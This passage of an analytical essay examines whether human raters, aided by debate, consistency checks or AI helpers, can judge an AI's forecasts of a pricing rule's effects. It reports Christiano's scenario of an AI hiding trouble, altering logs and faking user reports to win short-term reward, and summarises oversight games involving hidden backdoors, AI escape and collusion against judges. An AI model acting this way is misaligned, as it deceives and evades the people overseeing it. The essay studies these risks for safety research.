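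Narayanan and Kapoor's bet now looks poor. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that builders of AI forecasting systems are beating prediction markets by wide margins. If trained people hadn't reached the limit of what can be predicted about political questions, which many of them had studied hard, a rater with an hour to judge a pricing rule is unlikely to reach that limit in predicting how the rule will affect suppliers.

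### Predictable totals and averages

Chaos often makes the details of a system's behavior unpredictable while leaving its statistics predictable. Nobody can predict which disc the pinball will hit on its twentieth bounce, but someone who launches it a thousand times can estimate how long it usually stays between the discs. Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems and add that a superintelligence could predict the statistics better than people can.

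A rater can often judge a rule from overall statistics, without knowing what each supplier will do. If each of 1,000 suppliers has a 30% chance of leaving and they decide independently, about 300 will leave, and the number will almost certainly be between 250 and 350. But if suppliers leave because others have left, one departure can lead to hundreds more, which makes the total much harder to predict. The number of retweets is a total of this kind, and in Martin and colleagues' simulations, even a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could not fully predict it.

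Averages over many separate cases are easier to predict than single cases. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier model of Twitter that explained only about a third of the variation in how far individual posts spread, but whose predictions were almost perfectly accurate on average, with an R² of 0.98. This matters in training because a great many ratings shape an AI's behaviour. A casino can count on a profit over a year without being able to predict any single spin of a roulette wheel. An AI with a tiny advantage in foresight on each decision could likewise gain a lot over thousands of them, provided that the rater's errors are consistently in the same direction.

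By the same reasoning, an AI can win approval by exploiting errors that most raters share, without predicting any one rater precisely. This weakens a suggestion by Heninger and Johnson, who think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, and that this might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Such unpredictability might well prevent an AI from controlling one person precisely for years.

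Even statistical predictions can fail in chaotic systems. Heninger and Johnson describe some systems whose statistics change unpredictably, and others that settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. A marketplace could be like this if a new competitor or a change in the law altered how suppliers behave. Past averages would then mislead both the AI and the rater.

Some long-run processes also never settle into a fixed pattern that forecasters could use as a baseline. Economies have grown and technology has improved for centuries, and a planner who understood what drives them might foresee a great deal despite short-term noise. A defender of Barak and Edelman can answer that simple extrapolation captures most of what is predictable in such trends, and the rater can extrapolate too. This seems right for a trend that continues, but less convincing for a new technology,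 where someone who understands how it works may foresee a change that can't be extrapolated from past trends.

### Plans that avoid or damp the chaos

A planner only has to predict what its own plan will do. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the parts of the board where the ball moves chaotically. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. They can score highly without predicting 12 bounces between the discs.

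An AI could choose its plans in the same way. If it considers a thousand pricing rules, it can propose one whose effects it can foresee. Researchers measured the limits of prediction on topics they chose themselves, such as families' lives and the spread of tweets. Those limits may therefore understate how well an AI can predict what matters most for its own actions.

Choosing predictable plans doesn't automatically give the AI an advantage, because the rater may be able to predict their consequences too. For example, a contract that fixes the commission for five years makes the future clearer to everyone. Barak and Edelman also argue that elaborate strategies, with many branching moves and countermoves, are much less useful in an unpredictable world. The plans that remain useful are likely to be simpler, which gives a rater a better chance of understanding them.

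Sometimes, however, only someone who understands the method of control can see that the outcome is predictable. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over at the slightest disturbance, but it stays upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. An engineer who knows this can predict the pendulum's position an hour from now, while a rater who doesn't will expect it to fall. The engineer predicts better without having measured the pendulum any more precisely.

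Control of this kind usually needs constant correction. The pendulum falls when the motor stops, and a single well-aimed push wouldn't have kept it up. Likewise, the marketplace's AI would have much more influence over the suppliers if it could reset the commission every week than if it could set it only once. It could respond to each sign of trouble and steer towards a result that nobody could have predicted from the first decision alone. It might also know better than the rater what it would do in later weeks. The AI's foresight advantage over the rater could therefore be larger when the rater approves its continuing control of prices than when the rater approves a single price.

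### Early results and tampering

Raters can avoid some long forecasts by waiting. Martin and colleagues left out forecasts made after a post had started to spread, because these are much easier. People can predict a film's total takings far better once they have seen its opening weekend. Similarly, a rater who tries the pricing rule for a month can see how many suppliers have complained or left before deciding whether to keep it. The rater still has to guess what will happen later, but with more evidence.

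Christiano's main objection to Barak and Edelman concerns feedback of this kind. He agrees with much of their essay. He thinks AIs will probably have a comparative advantage in short, well-defined decisions, and he too is sceptical of stories in which an AI outwits humanity with extremely long plans. But he argues that an AI can cause serious trouble without any advantage at long horizons.

His example is an AI that writes software for a business. It understands code, servers and users very well, but is no better than a person at long-term planning. The business could reward it for code that looks good on paper and comes with a convincing explanation, or it could run the code and base the reward on how the servers perform and what users say in the first hour. Testing code by running it is extremely useful, so Christiano expects businesses to feel pressure to reward results. Training then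 favours code that works well, but also code that hides evidence of trouble, alters the logs or fakes users' reports. To score well through such deception, the AI needs to predict only what the business will see within the hour.

Suppose the business discovers some of the tampering weeks later, perhaps by talking to users, and trains the AI against it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the business would eventually discover. In the second case, its goals now extend over a longer horizon. It still doesn't need to be better than people at long-term planning, since it can use its short-term skills to keep the business from finding out. In 2022 Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance of a significant problem like this if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

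One objection is that tampering would hurt the business, giving it good reason to investigate. The AI would have to hide the tampering extremely well, and some of the damage would probably show. Christiano replies that the AI needn't hide it that well. When a problem becomes common enough to cost money, the business can often train away the visible cases quickly, without learning whether the AI has stopped tampering or only become more careful.

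Long-range unpredictability does little to settle this disagreement. The AI may not know how its code will affect the business in ten years, but the logs cover only the first hour. Whether the tampering succeeds depends mainly on how well the business can check the code and the logs.

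## The case that checking a prediction is easier than making it

A rater who can't work out what a pricing rule will do may still be able to check someone else's forecast. Suppose the marketplace's AI has to state the consequences it expects and its reasons. If the rater can check these reliably, the AI's better foresight does little harm, because the rater can reject any rule whose forecast fails the check.

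### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

Suppose a courier wants a round trip that visits each of 60 towns exactly once, using only existing roads. In the worst case, the time known methods need to find such a route grows exponentially with the number of towns. Anyone can check a proposed route in minutes by tracing it on the map and ticking off the towns. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP for the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

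In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks, people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the behaviour that leads to it. They use the round-trip problem to support this assumption, which underlies their plan for training AI. If the assumption holds, people could train AIs to do things that people can't do themselves.

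However, the assumption is about evaluating outcomes, and the marketplace's rater has to score the rule before there is an outcome. Leike and colleagues accept that unaided people can't evaluate some tasks with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. They also make an exception for yes-or-no questions. If the rater asks whether suppliers will leave and the AI just answers "no", the rater has nothing to check and must work out the answer from scratch. Leike and colleagues think an explanation restores the advantage of evaluation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

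An explanation can still contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) therefore propose having a second AI attack the explanation. The two AIs take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

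One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one AI, Alice, says how many primes are below a million and how many of those are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is also wrong, and the other AI, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge settles the count with a few additions and one test instead of a million tests.

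Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited ability and play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in board games of limited length and is widely believed to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since no real AI could play perfectly on all such problems.

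The analogy is weakest for forecasts. Debaters can settle a dispute about a simulation by halving it, as with the primes, but only if each step follows from the last without randomness. If the simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the end result is absurd. For example, the AI could describe two years in which slightly more suppliers than average stay every month. No single month looks odd, but if each independently has a 50% chance of being above average, the chance of 24 in a row is about one in 17 million. An honest opponent can sometimes point out that the ups and downs don't cancel, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always such a pattern to point to. They left open how to debate random processes.

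### What a rater can check in a forecast

Suppose the AI gives an 11% chance that many small suppliers will leave within two years if the commission rises. The forecast has four parts:

| Part | Example | How the rater can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The main competitor charges a higher commission | Look them up |
| Causal steps | Suppliers who move lose their customer reviews, so they hesitate to move | Question each step and compare it with past cases |
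| Final probability | The chance that many leave is 11% | No short check |
| Completeness | Nothing else important affects their decision | No short check |

Checking is clearly easier than forecasting for the first two parts. A rater might never have thought of the reviews, but can quickly see why they matter and ask a few suppliers about them.

We can't check the final probability the way we can check a route against a map. Two careful people could accept the same facts and causal steps and still reach different probabilities, such as 11% and 30%.

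The outcome of a single forecast does little to show whether the forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.7 probability that the suppliers will leave, another gives 0.6, and the rater considers them equally likely to be right. If the suppliers leave, the rater should raise the probability that the first forecaster is right from 50% to only 54%. To pick the right forecaster 95% of the time, the rater would need about 240 independent cases like this one.

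Judging by single outcomes can reward exaggeration. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano give the example of two debaters predicting an event that has a 98% chance of happening. If one says 98% and the other says 99.99%, the second looks better 98% of the time, so a debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano stopped counting wins and used a score that, like the Brier score, gives debaters no reason to exaggerate, but it also needs many cases to tell the debaters apart.

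Omissions can do even more damage. Suppose the rater starts with even odds that the suppliers will leave. The AI reports three independent facts, each twice as likely if the suppliers will stay, so the rater lowers the chance of leaving to 11%. The AI doesn't mention two other facts, each ten times as likely if the suppliers will leave. With all five facts, the chance of leaving is 93%. The rater could confirm every fact and inference in the AI's report and still have an estimate that is off by more than 80 percentage points.

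Leike and colleagues see the same danger when people split an evaluation into parts. If the parts leave out some aspect of the outcome, training may push that aspect in any direction. They suggest having a second AI look for what the parts omit. In the marketplace, a second AI that pointed out just one of the missing facts would raise the rater's estimate from 11% to 56%.

An omission from a prediction is easy to confirm once someone finds it. One example is enough to prove that a rule has a harmful effect, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible harmful effect.

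Critics who deny that checking is generally easier often start by pointing out that NP is by definition the class of problems with easily checked solutions, so the belief that P and NP differ implies nothing about other problems. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will. A company that buys software from a contractor may also find it harder to confirm that the code has no security holes than to write safe code itself. These critics suspect that people overestimate how easy checking is because they mostly delegate work that is easy to check.

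One reply is that a rater doesn't have to judge every possible proposal. The company can send back any code it can't follow and ask for something simpler. Another is that security holes are hard to find but usually easy to recognise once someone points them out, so the company can pay others to look for them. The critics answer that juries often reach wrong verdicts even after a lawyer has explained the flaws in the other side's case.

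The rater can check an objection to the pricing rule much more easily than a claim that there are no objections, so the rater's protection depends on someone finding the objections that matter. If only the AI that proposed the rule can find them, the rater still has to trust that AI.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

A rater can also check the AI's forecasts against one another. If the AI gives a 60% chance that the suppliers will leave and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that they will stay, even a rater who knows nothing about suppliers can see that at least one forecast must be wrong.

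Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles, then had a language model write logically related questions. They asked the forecasting models each question separately and applied ten checks to their answers. One check covers conditional probabilities. If the competitor has a 0.5 chance of cutting its fees, and suppliers have a 0.8 chance of leaving if it does, the chance of both must be 0.4.

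To measure a contradiction, they calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability p that something happens and q that it doesn't, the sure profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count anything from there upwards as a failure. By this standard OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the checks of this type on the website questions.

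They then compared the contradictions with the models' Brier scores:

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that models with fewer contradictions forecast better. The 0.92 correlation is strong, but it is the highest of many and comes from only 14 forecasters, several of which were the same model with different instructions. Paleka and colleagues also warn that better models may simply be better at both tasks. Still, the models' error rates on a general-knowledge test correlated less strongly with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check probably measures more than general ability.

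Later papers also find that consistency and accuracy tend to go together, but they differ on how consistent models are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled simple relations reliably, such as outcomes that exclude each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which used stock market data, found more contradictions among forecasts with many logical connections. It also found that models differed more in consistency than in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that even systems competitive with expert human forecasters contradict themselves.

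Removing the contradictions doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with one another, the model became more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues note that forcing forecasts to agree can even reduce accuracy. Suppose an AI gives a 90% chance that suppliers leave, which is right, and a 50% chance that they stay, which is wrong. The nearest consistent pair is 70% and 30%, so the correction makes the first forecast worse and the second better. Yuan and colleagues improved both consistency and accuracy by training a second model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling them.

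A deliberate slant is harder to catch than a careless error. Suppose an AI greatly overstates suppliers' loyalty and bases every forecast on that assumption. Its forecasts will be perfectly consistent with each other, because probabilities derived from a single picture of the world are consistent even if the picture is false. Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI trained to be consistent could learn to pass consistency checks without forecasting any better.

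The need to stay consistent still makes lying harder. An AI that understates the chance that suppliers will leave within two years may also have to understate how many will complain next month, and the rater can soon count the complaints. This protects the rater only if the slant affects something the rater will see in time. It doesn't help if suppliers keep quiet until their contracts run out.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

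Debate relies on the opponent to find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest example is a number so large that nobody can find its factors, although a quick test proves it has some. A dishonest debater claims it has none and splits the claim in two, saying that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one half is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can keep splitting, and almost every piece the judge looks at will be true.

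The same trick works in ordinary logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely as not to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is false because a true statement can't imply a false one. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

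An honest argument can look the same to a judge as a dishonest one. It may have many steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust such an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few.

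Barnes and Christiano say that debate mainly checks step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious problem for forecasts, because much of an AI's foresight may come from patterns in its training examples. They add that even human experts are justifiably 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

One remedy is to make the AI write out its whole argument in steps that people can judge, so that its opponent can check every step and point out a bad one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that human judges then need to check only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument may be far too long to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

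This remedy requires more human judgements when those judgements are uncertain. Suppose an error of one percentage point in each judgement can shift the conclusion by up to K points. The number of human judgements needed then grows with the square of K. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the remedy saves work only if K is well below 100, which means the errors must mostly not accumulate.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) remove the need to write everything out by changing the opponent's task. One AI, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question a person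 can judge. At each stage the prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong.

Suppose the prover splits a claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can still give the whole claim a very low probability without finding the flaw, because it expects one part to be false.

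Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator does well on average without vastly more computing power. But the proof uses the true answers to construct this estimator, so it doesn't show that training would find one. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so the splits have to be small.

An honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts can't greatly change the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. This definition comes from a 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of those positive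 studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong and no two fail together, the conclusion has a 50% chance of being wrong.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With five rounds of splitting, a useful training signal requires on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates when ρ is 4, and on the order of 10⁵, or 100,000, when ρ is 10.

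The marketplace's AI would therefore do better to support its forecast with many separate pieces of evidence, such as supplier surveys and the results of earlier commission increases, than with one long chain of inferences. If it has only the chain, it will tend to lose the debate even when its forecast is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because their method can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The rater would reject some good pricing rules, but the AI couldn't win approval for a bad one just by making its argument hard to follow.

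Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a judge may still get a particular case wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer method with worst-case guarantees, under the stricter requirement that a debater's best strategy be best whatever the opponent does.

In all these methods, people answer the smallest questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they haven't solved. A judge can look up a competitor's commission, but some of the smallest questions in a debate about the pricing rule will be forecasts, such as how much a typical supplier would mind losing its reviews. If most people underestimate how readily suppliers move, even a perfectly conducted debate could reach the wrong answer.

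## The case that raters can use AI too

A rater who doesn't know how readily suppliers move can ask another AI. The marketplace could give its rater a forecasting system that has read the same messages as the pricing AI, but whose reward doesn't depend on whether the rule is approved. The relevant comparison would then be between the pricing AI and a rater with this helper, not the rater alone.

Barak and Edelman build their essay around two imagined firms that compete with each other. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. In the first firm, the advisers simulate what each decision might do and explain the effects in terms of something the firm can measure, such as the market share it would gain by selling a product at a loss. The chief executive decides and later judges the results. The all-AI firm could follow a strategy that has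 no short explanation and whose benefits appear only at the end, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because of an enormous tree of possible replies. The firm's owners would have to trust such a strategy blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that these strategies work well enough in an unpredictable world to give the all-AI firm much of an advantage.

They expect AI to be most useful for work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. A two-year forecast doesn't fit this description well, because AI can produce it in minutes but nobody can grade it until the two years have passed.

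A footnote to the essay describes a less encouraging precedent from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer contributed anything. But a person who follows a strong program's moves still plays as well as the program. Matching the helper's forecast in the same way may be enough for a rater, who only needs to be about as well informed as the pricing AI.

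Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people train AIs whose work they can't judge unaided. The goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for its output and could reflect on the decision without limit. The helper systems identify those reasons and break questions that are too hard for people to judge into ones they can hopefully judge reliably. Many researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let a weaker system supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists debate and self-critique among these methods.

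Feedback that met DeepMind's standard would remove most of the AI's advantage in predicting consequences. If the AI proposed the pricing rule because of what it expected suppliers to do, the rater would learn what it expected. But the AI might know that the suppliers will leave and propose the rule for unrelated reasons. The rater could then understand all of those reasons without learning that the suppliers will leave, so the helper also has to ask what else the AI knows.

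### How the gap could stay small while both sides improve

An unaided rater falls further behind whenever the pricing AI improves, but a rater who adopts a helper's forecasts improves with the helper. Suppose the pricing AI's probabilities are off by 0.2 today, each year's models halve the error, and the helper is always a year older than the pricing AI. The unaided rater is off by 0.4 every year. The foresight advantage is the difference between the squared errors:

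| | AI's error | Helper's error | Advantage over unaided rater | Advantage over rater who adopts helper's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| In one year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| In two years | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.008 |

The helper never catches up, but its lag matters less each year because both AIs approach the ceiling. But companies will probably give better AIs harder work. If the marketplace moves on from pricing rules to five-year strategies, both AIs will again make large errors at first, and the gap may hold steady. It would widen if the work got harder more quickly than the models improved.

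### What people do with an AI's forecast

The calculation assumes that the rater adopts the helper's forecast, and in experiments people often don't.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, which was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things happen. The control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts. Errors in both GPT-4 Turbo groups were 24% to 28% smaller than in the control group.

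The biased version helped about as much as the good one. When the researchers asked the biased version directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, against 20% for the good version, so people must have discounted some of its advice or used it for something other than the final number. One question, about Bitcoin, had a large effect on this comparison. Without it, the good version reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Every group contained people, so we can't tell from the trial whether people improved on the AI's own forecasts.

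*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared AIs working alone with people and with combinations of the two. Models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model ordered about 79% of pairs of projects correctly, and the best person about 60%. No combination of people and models beat the best model.

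In a small pilot, Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, some of them with help from one of four models. Ming then grouped the assisted people by how they had used the AI:

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the AI's answer with little added reasoning | 24 | 0.104 |
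| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |

The 42 assisted people averaged about 0.136, hardly better than without AI and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. This is a concern for raters, because they often have an opinion before they consult anyone. The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI did better than even the best model, which scored 0.046. But they also scored much higher than the others on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they may have been better forecasters to begin with, and nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

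Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

Pride may explain some of the loss. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI with 85% accuracy outperformed every worker, and every worker improved with its advice. Some workers then did better than the AI, but about a quarter fewer did so when others could see how much they relied on it. A company that wants its raters to use an AI helper well should probably not treat agreement with it as a sign of laziness.

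People also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a rater and their AI helper have both read a survey that doubles the odds that suppliers will stay. Starting from even odds, each arrives at 67%. If the rater treats the helper's 67% as new evidence, they move to 80%, although there was only one survey. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this *correlation neglect*. In its model, a person and an AI who know different things do better together at first, but as the AI improves, its forecast alone eventually becomes better than the assisted person's.

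Practice could teach raters when to trust an AI helper. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 earlier experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. When the AI explained its advice but people were never told the right answers, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When people got both explanations and answers, they tended to do about 0.3 better, though this could be due to chance, and no experiment compared the same task with and without feedback. They add that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. That could be a problem for the marketplace's rater, who waits two years for an outcome that may depend heavily on luck.

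Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* still argues for combining superforecasters with AI, though the firm sells human forecasts. This may be right for the best people, since Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between professionals and the top AI forecasters. But few raters are professional forecasters, and most would probably do best to adopt a good AI helper's forecast unchanged. That would close the gap just as well, but the raters' accuracy would then depend entirely on the helper.

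### Overseers weaker than the AI they oversee

How well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one depends on the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or correctly judge an opponent. They measured general strength by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between chatbots' answers. With a gap of 400 points, people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed across such a gap:

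| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two AIs argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company in five simulated months | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking at random. The estimates are also favorable to the overseer in one respect, because they assume it can work through AIs of intermediate strength whenever this helps. Wider gaps in capability generally make oversight less likely to succeed.

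The results are more encouraging if both sides improve while the gap between them stays fixed. In debates about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at persuading judges. Engels and colleagues found much the same in debates on reading comprehension and logic, but on a fourth set of questions neither side improved much. In Mafia and the wargame, overseers also gained more from general strength than their opponents did. The attackers gained more only in the backdoor game, and that was because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them any better.

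These games mostly test whether an overseer can detect deception, and the models deceived because they were instructed to. None required forecasting real events, where the stronger AI's extra knowledge might matter more than its skill at hiding things.

### Helpers with the same blind spots

A rater's AI helper may miss whatever the pricing AI misses, especially if both learned from similar data. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so asking several similar ones adds little. The best combinations included accurate models that differed from the rest, such as Grok 4. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that discussion improves forecasts when the models are different, but not when they are copies of one model.

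But if neither the pricing AI nor the rater's AI helper predicts that suppliers will leave, the pricing AI has no foresight advantage over the rater. Shared blind spots still matter, because training can reinforce a harmful rule when nobody, including the AI that proposed it, predicted the harm. A rater therefore has reason to consult both a model similar to the pricing AI, which is the most likely to predict what the pricing AI predicts, and a quite different model, to catch what the similar ones miss.

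People may make much the same forecasting errors as an AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on ForecastBench and found a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. Combining the two sets of forecasts with a cautious rule gave a squared error of 0.154, the same as the people's forecasts alone after correction for their typical errors. Telling GPT-5 to be contrarian cut the correlation to 0.50, but the combined error fell only to 0.153.

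The correlation of 0.96 between people's errors and GPT-5's probably overstates how many misunderstandings they share. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, everyone who forecast 70% is wrong by the same amount, so even two perfect forecasters would make perfectly correlated errors. For forecasts of 43 social-science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22. Byun and Wilder also required their rule to help even if the rater didn't know how accurate the AI was. A rater who knew the AI's record could rely on it more.

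### Who checks the helper

If the rater can't judge the pricing AI, they may be no better at judging the helper. Developers can partly address this by scoring the helper's forecasts in training against what happened instead of using raters' opinions, so that it isn't rewarded for being persuasive. But only short-term forecasts can be checked quickly, so the rater would have to assume that a helper with a good record over a month is also reliable over two years. Using two helpers from different developers would make it less likely that both mislead the rater in the same way, though Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AIs might collaborate to deceive a judge.

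Developers could also work up to the pricing AI in steps. People would check a weak AI, which would help check a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues model this as a chain in which every step must succeed. A chain of four steps succeeds 41% of the time if each step succeeds 80% of the time, and 96% if each succeeds 99%. Smaller steps make each check easier but add chances to fail. In the model, extra steps help most when, between two equally strong AIs, overseeing is easier than evading oversight. When evading is easier, a single step tends to be best.

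### An AI newer than any trusted helper

Developers need time to establish that a helper AI is reliable, and by then the AI it helps raters judge may be a newer model. This is almost unavoidable for long-term forecasts. A helper with a track record on live two-year forecasts must be at least two years old, so it may be far weaker than the AI being judged.

For shorter forecasts, specialised tools may let raters keep up with newer general models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If so, a rater using a six-month-old specialised system could still match a brand-new general model. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had earlier estimated the lead at nine months.

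The rater loses this head start if the pricing AI uses the same tools, or if its developer trains it specifically to predict suppliers. The helper also needs the same information as the pricing AI, since access to the suppliers' messages may matter more than six months of progress. A constant lag in months could also mean a growing lag in capability if progress speeds up.

### What has to hold as AIs improve

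A helper can close the gap only if it forecasts the effects of this kind of action nearly as well as the pricing AI does and the rater gives its forecast enough weight. Better models can't make up for a rater who gives the forecast too little weight. For example, a rater who always moves only halfway towards the helper's forecast would still leave a quarter of the unaided gap, even if the helper and the pricing AI both became perfect.

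Assistance would also fail if the newest AIs' foresight came increasingly from knowledge that older helpers lacked, or if the pricing AI learned to persuade raters to ignore their helpers. A rater who automatically adopts the helper's forecast is safer from such persuasion, but won't catch the helper's mistakes.

Raters also have to use the help they have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the oversight companies are capable of from the oversight they achieve, because they may skip it to save money or time. A specialised forecast that Alexander bought in July 2026 took five minutes and cost $8. That is little to spend on checking a pricing rule that could cost the marketplace $1.5 million, but at that price a training run with a million ratings would need $8 million of forecasts. Developers would be tempted to buy forecasts for a small sample and train a cheaper reward model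 to imitate the resulting ratings. Most of the AI's actions would then be rated by a model that is worse at predicting consequences than the AI that helped the raters.

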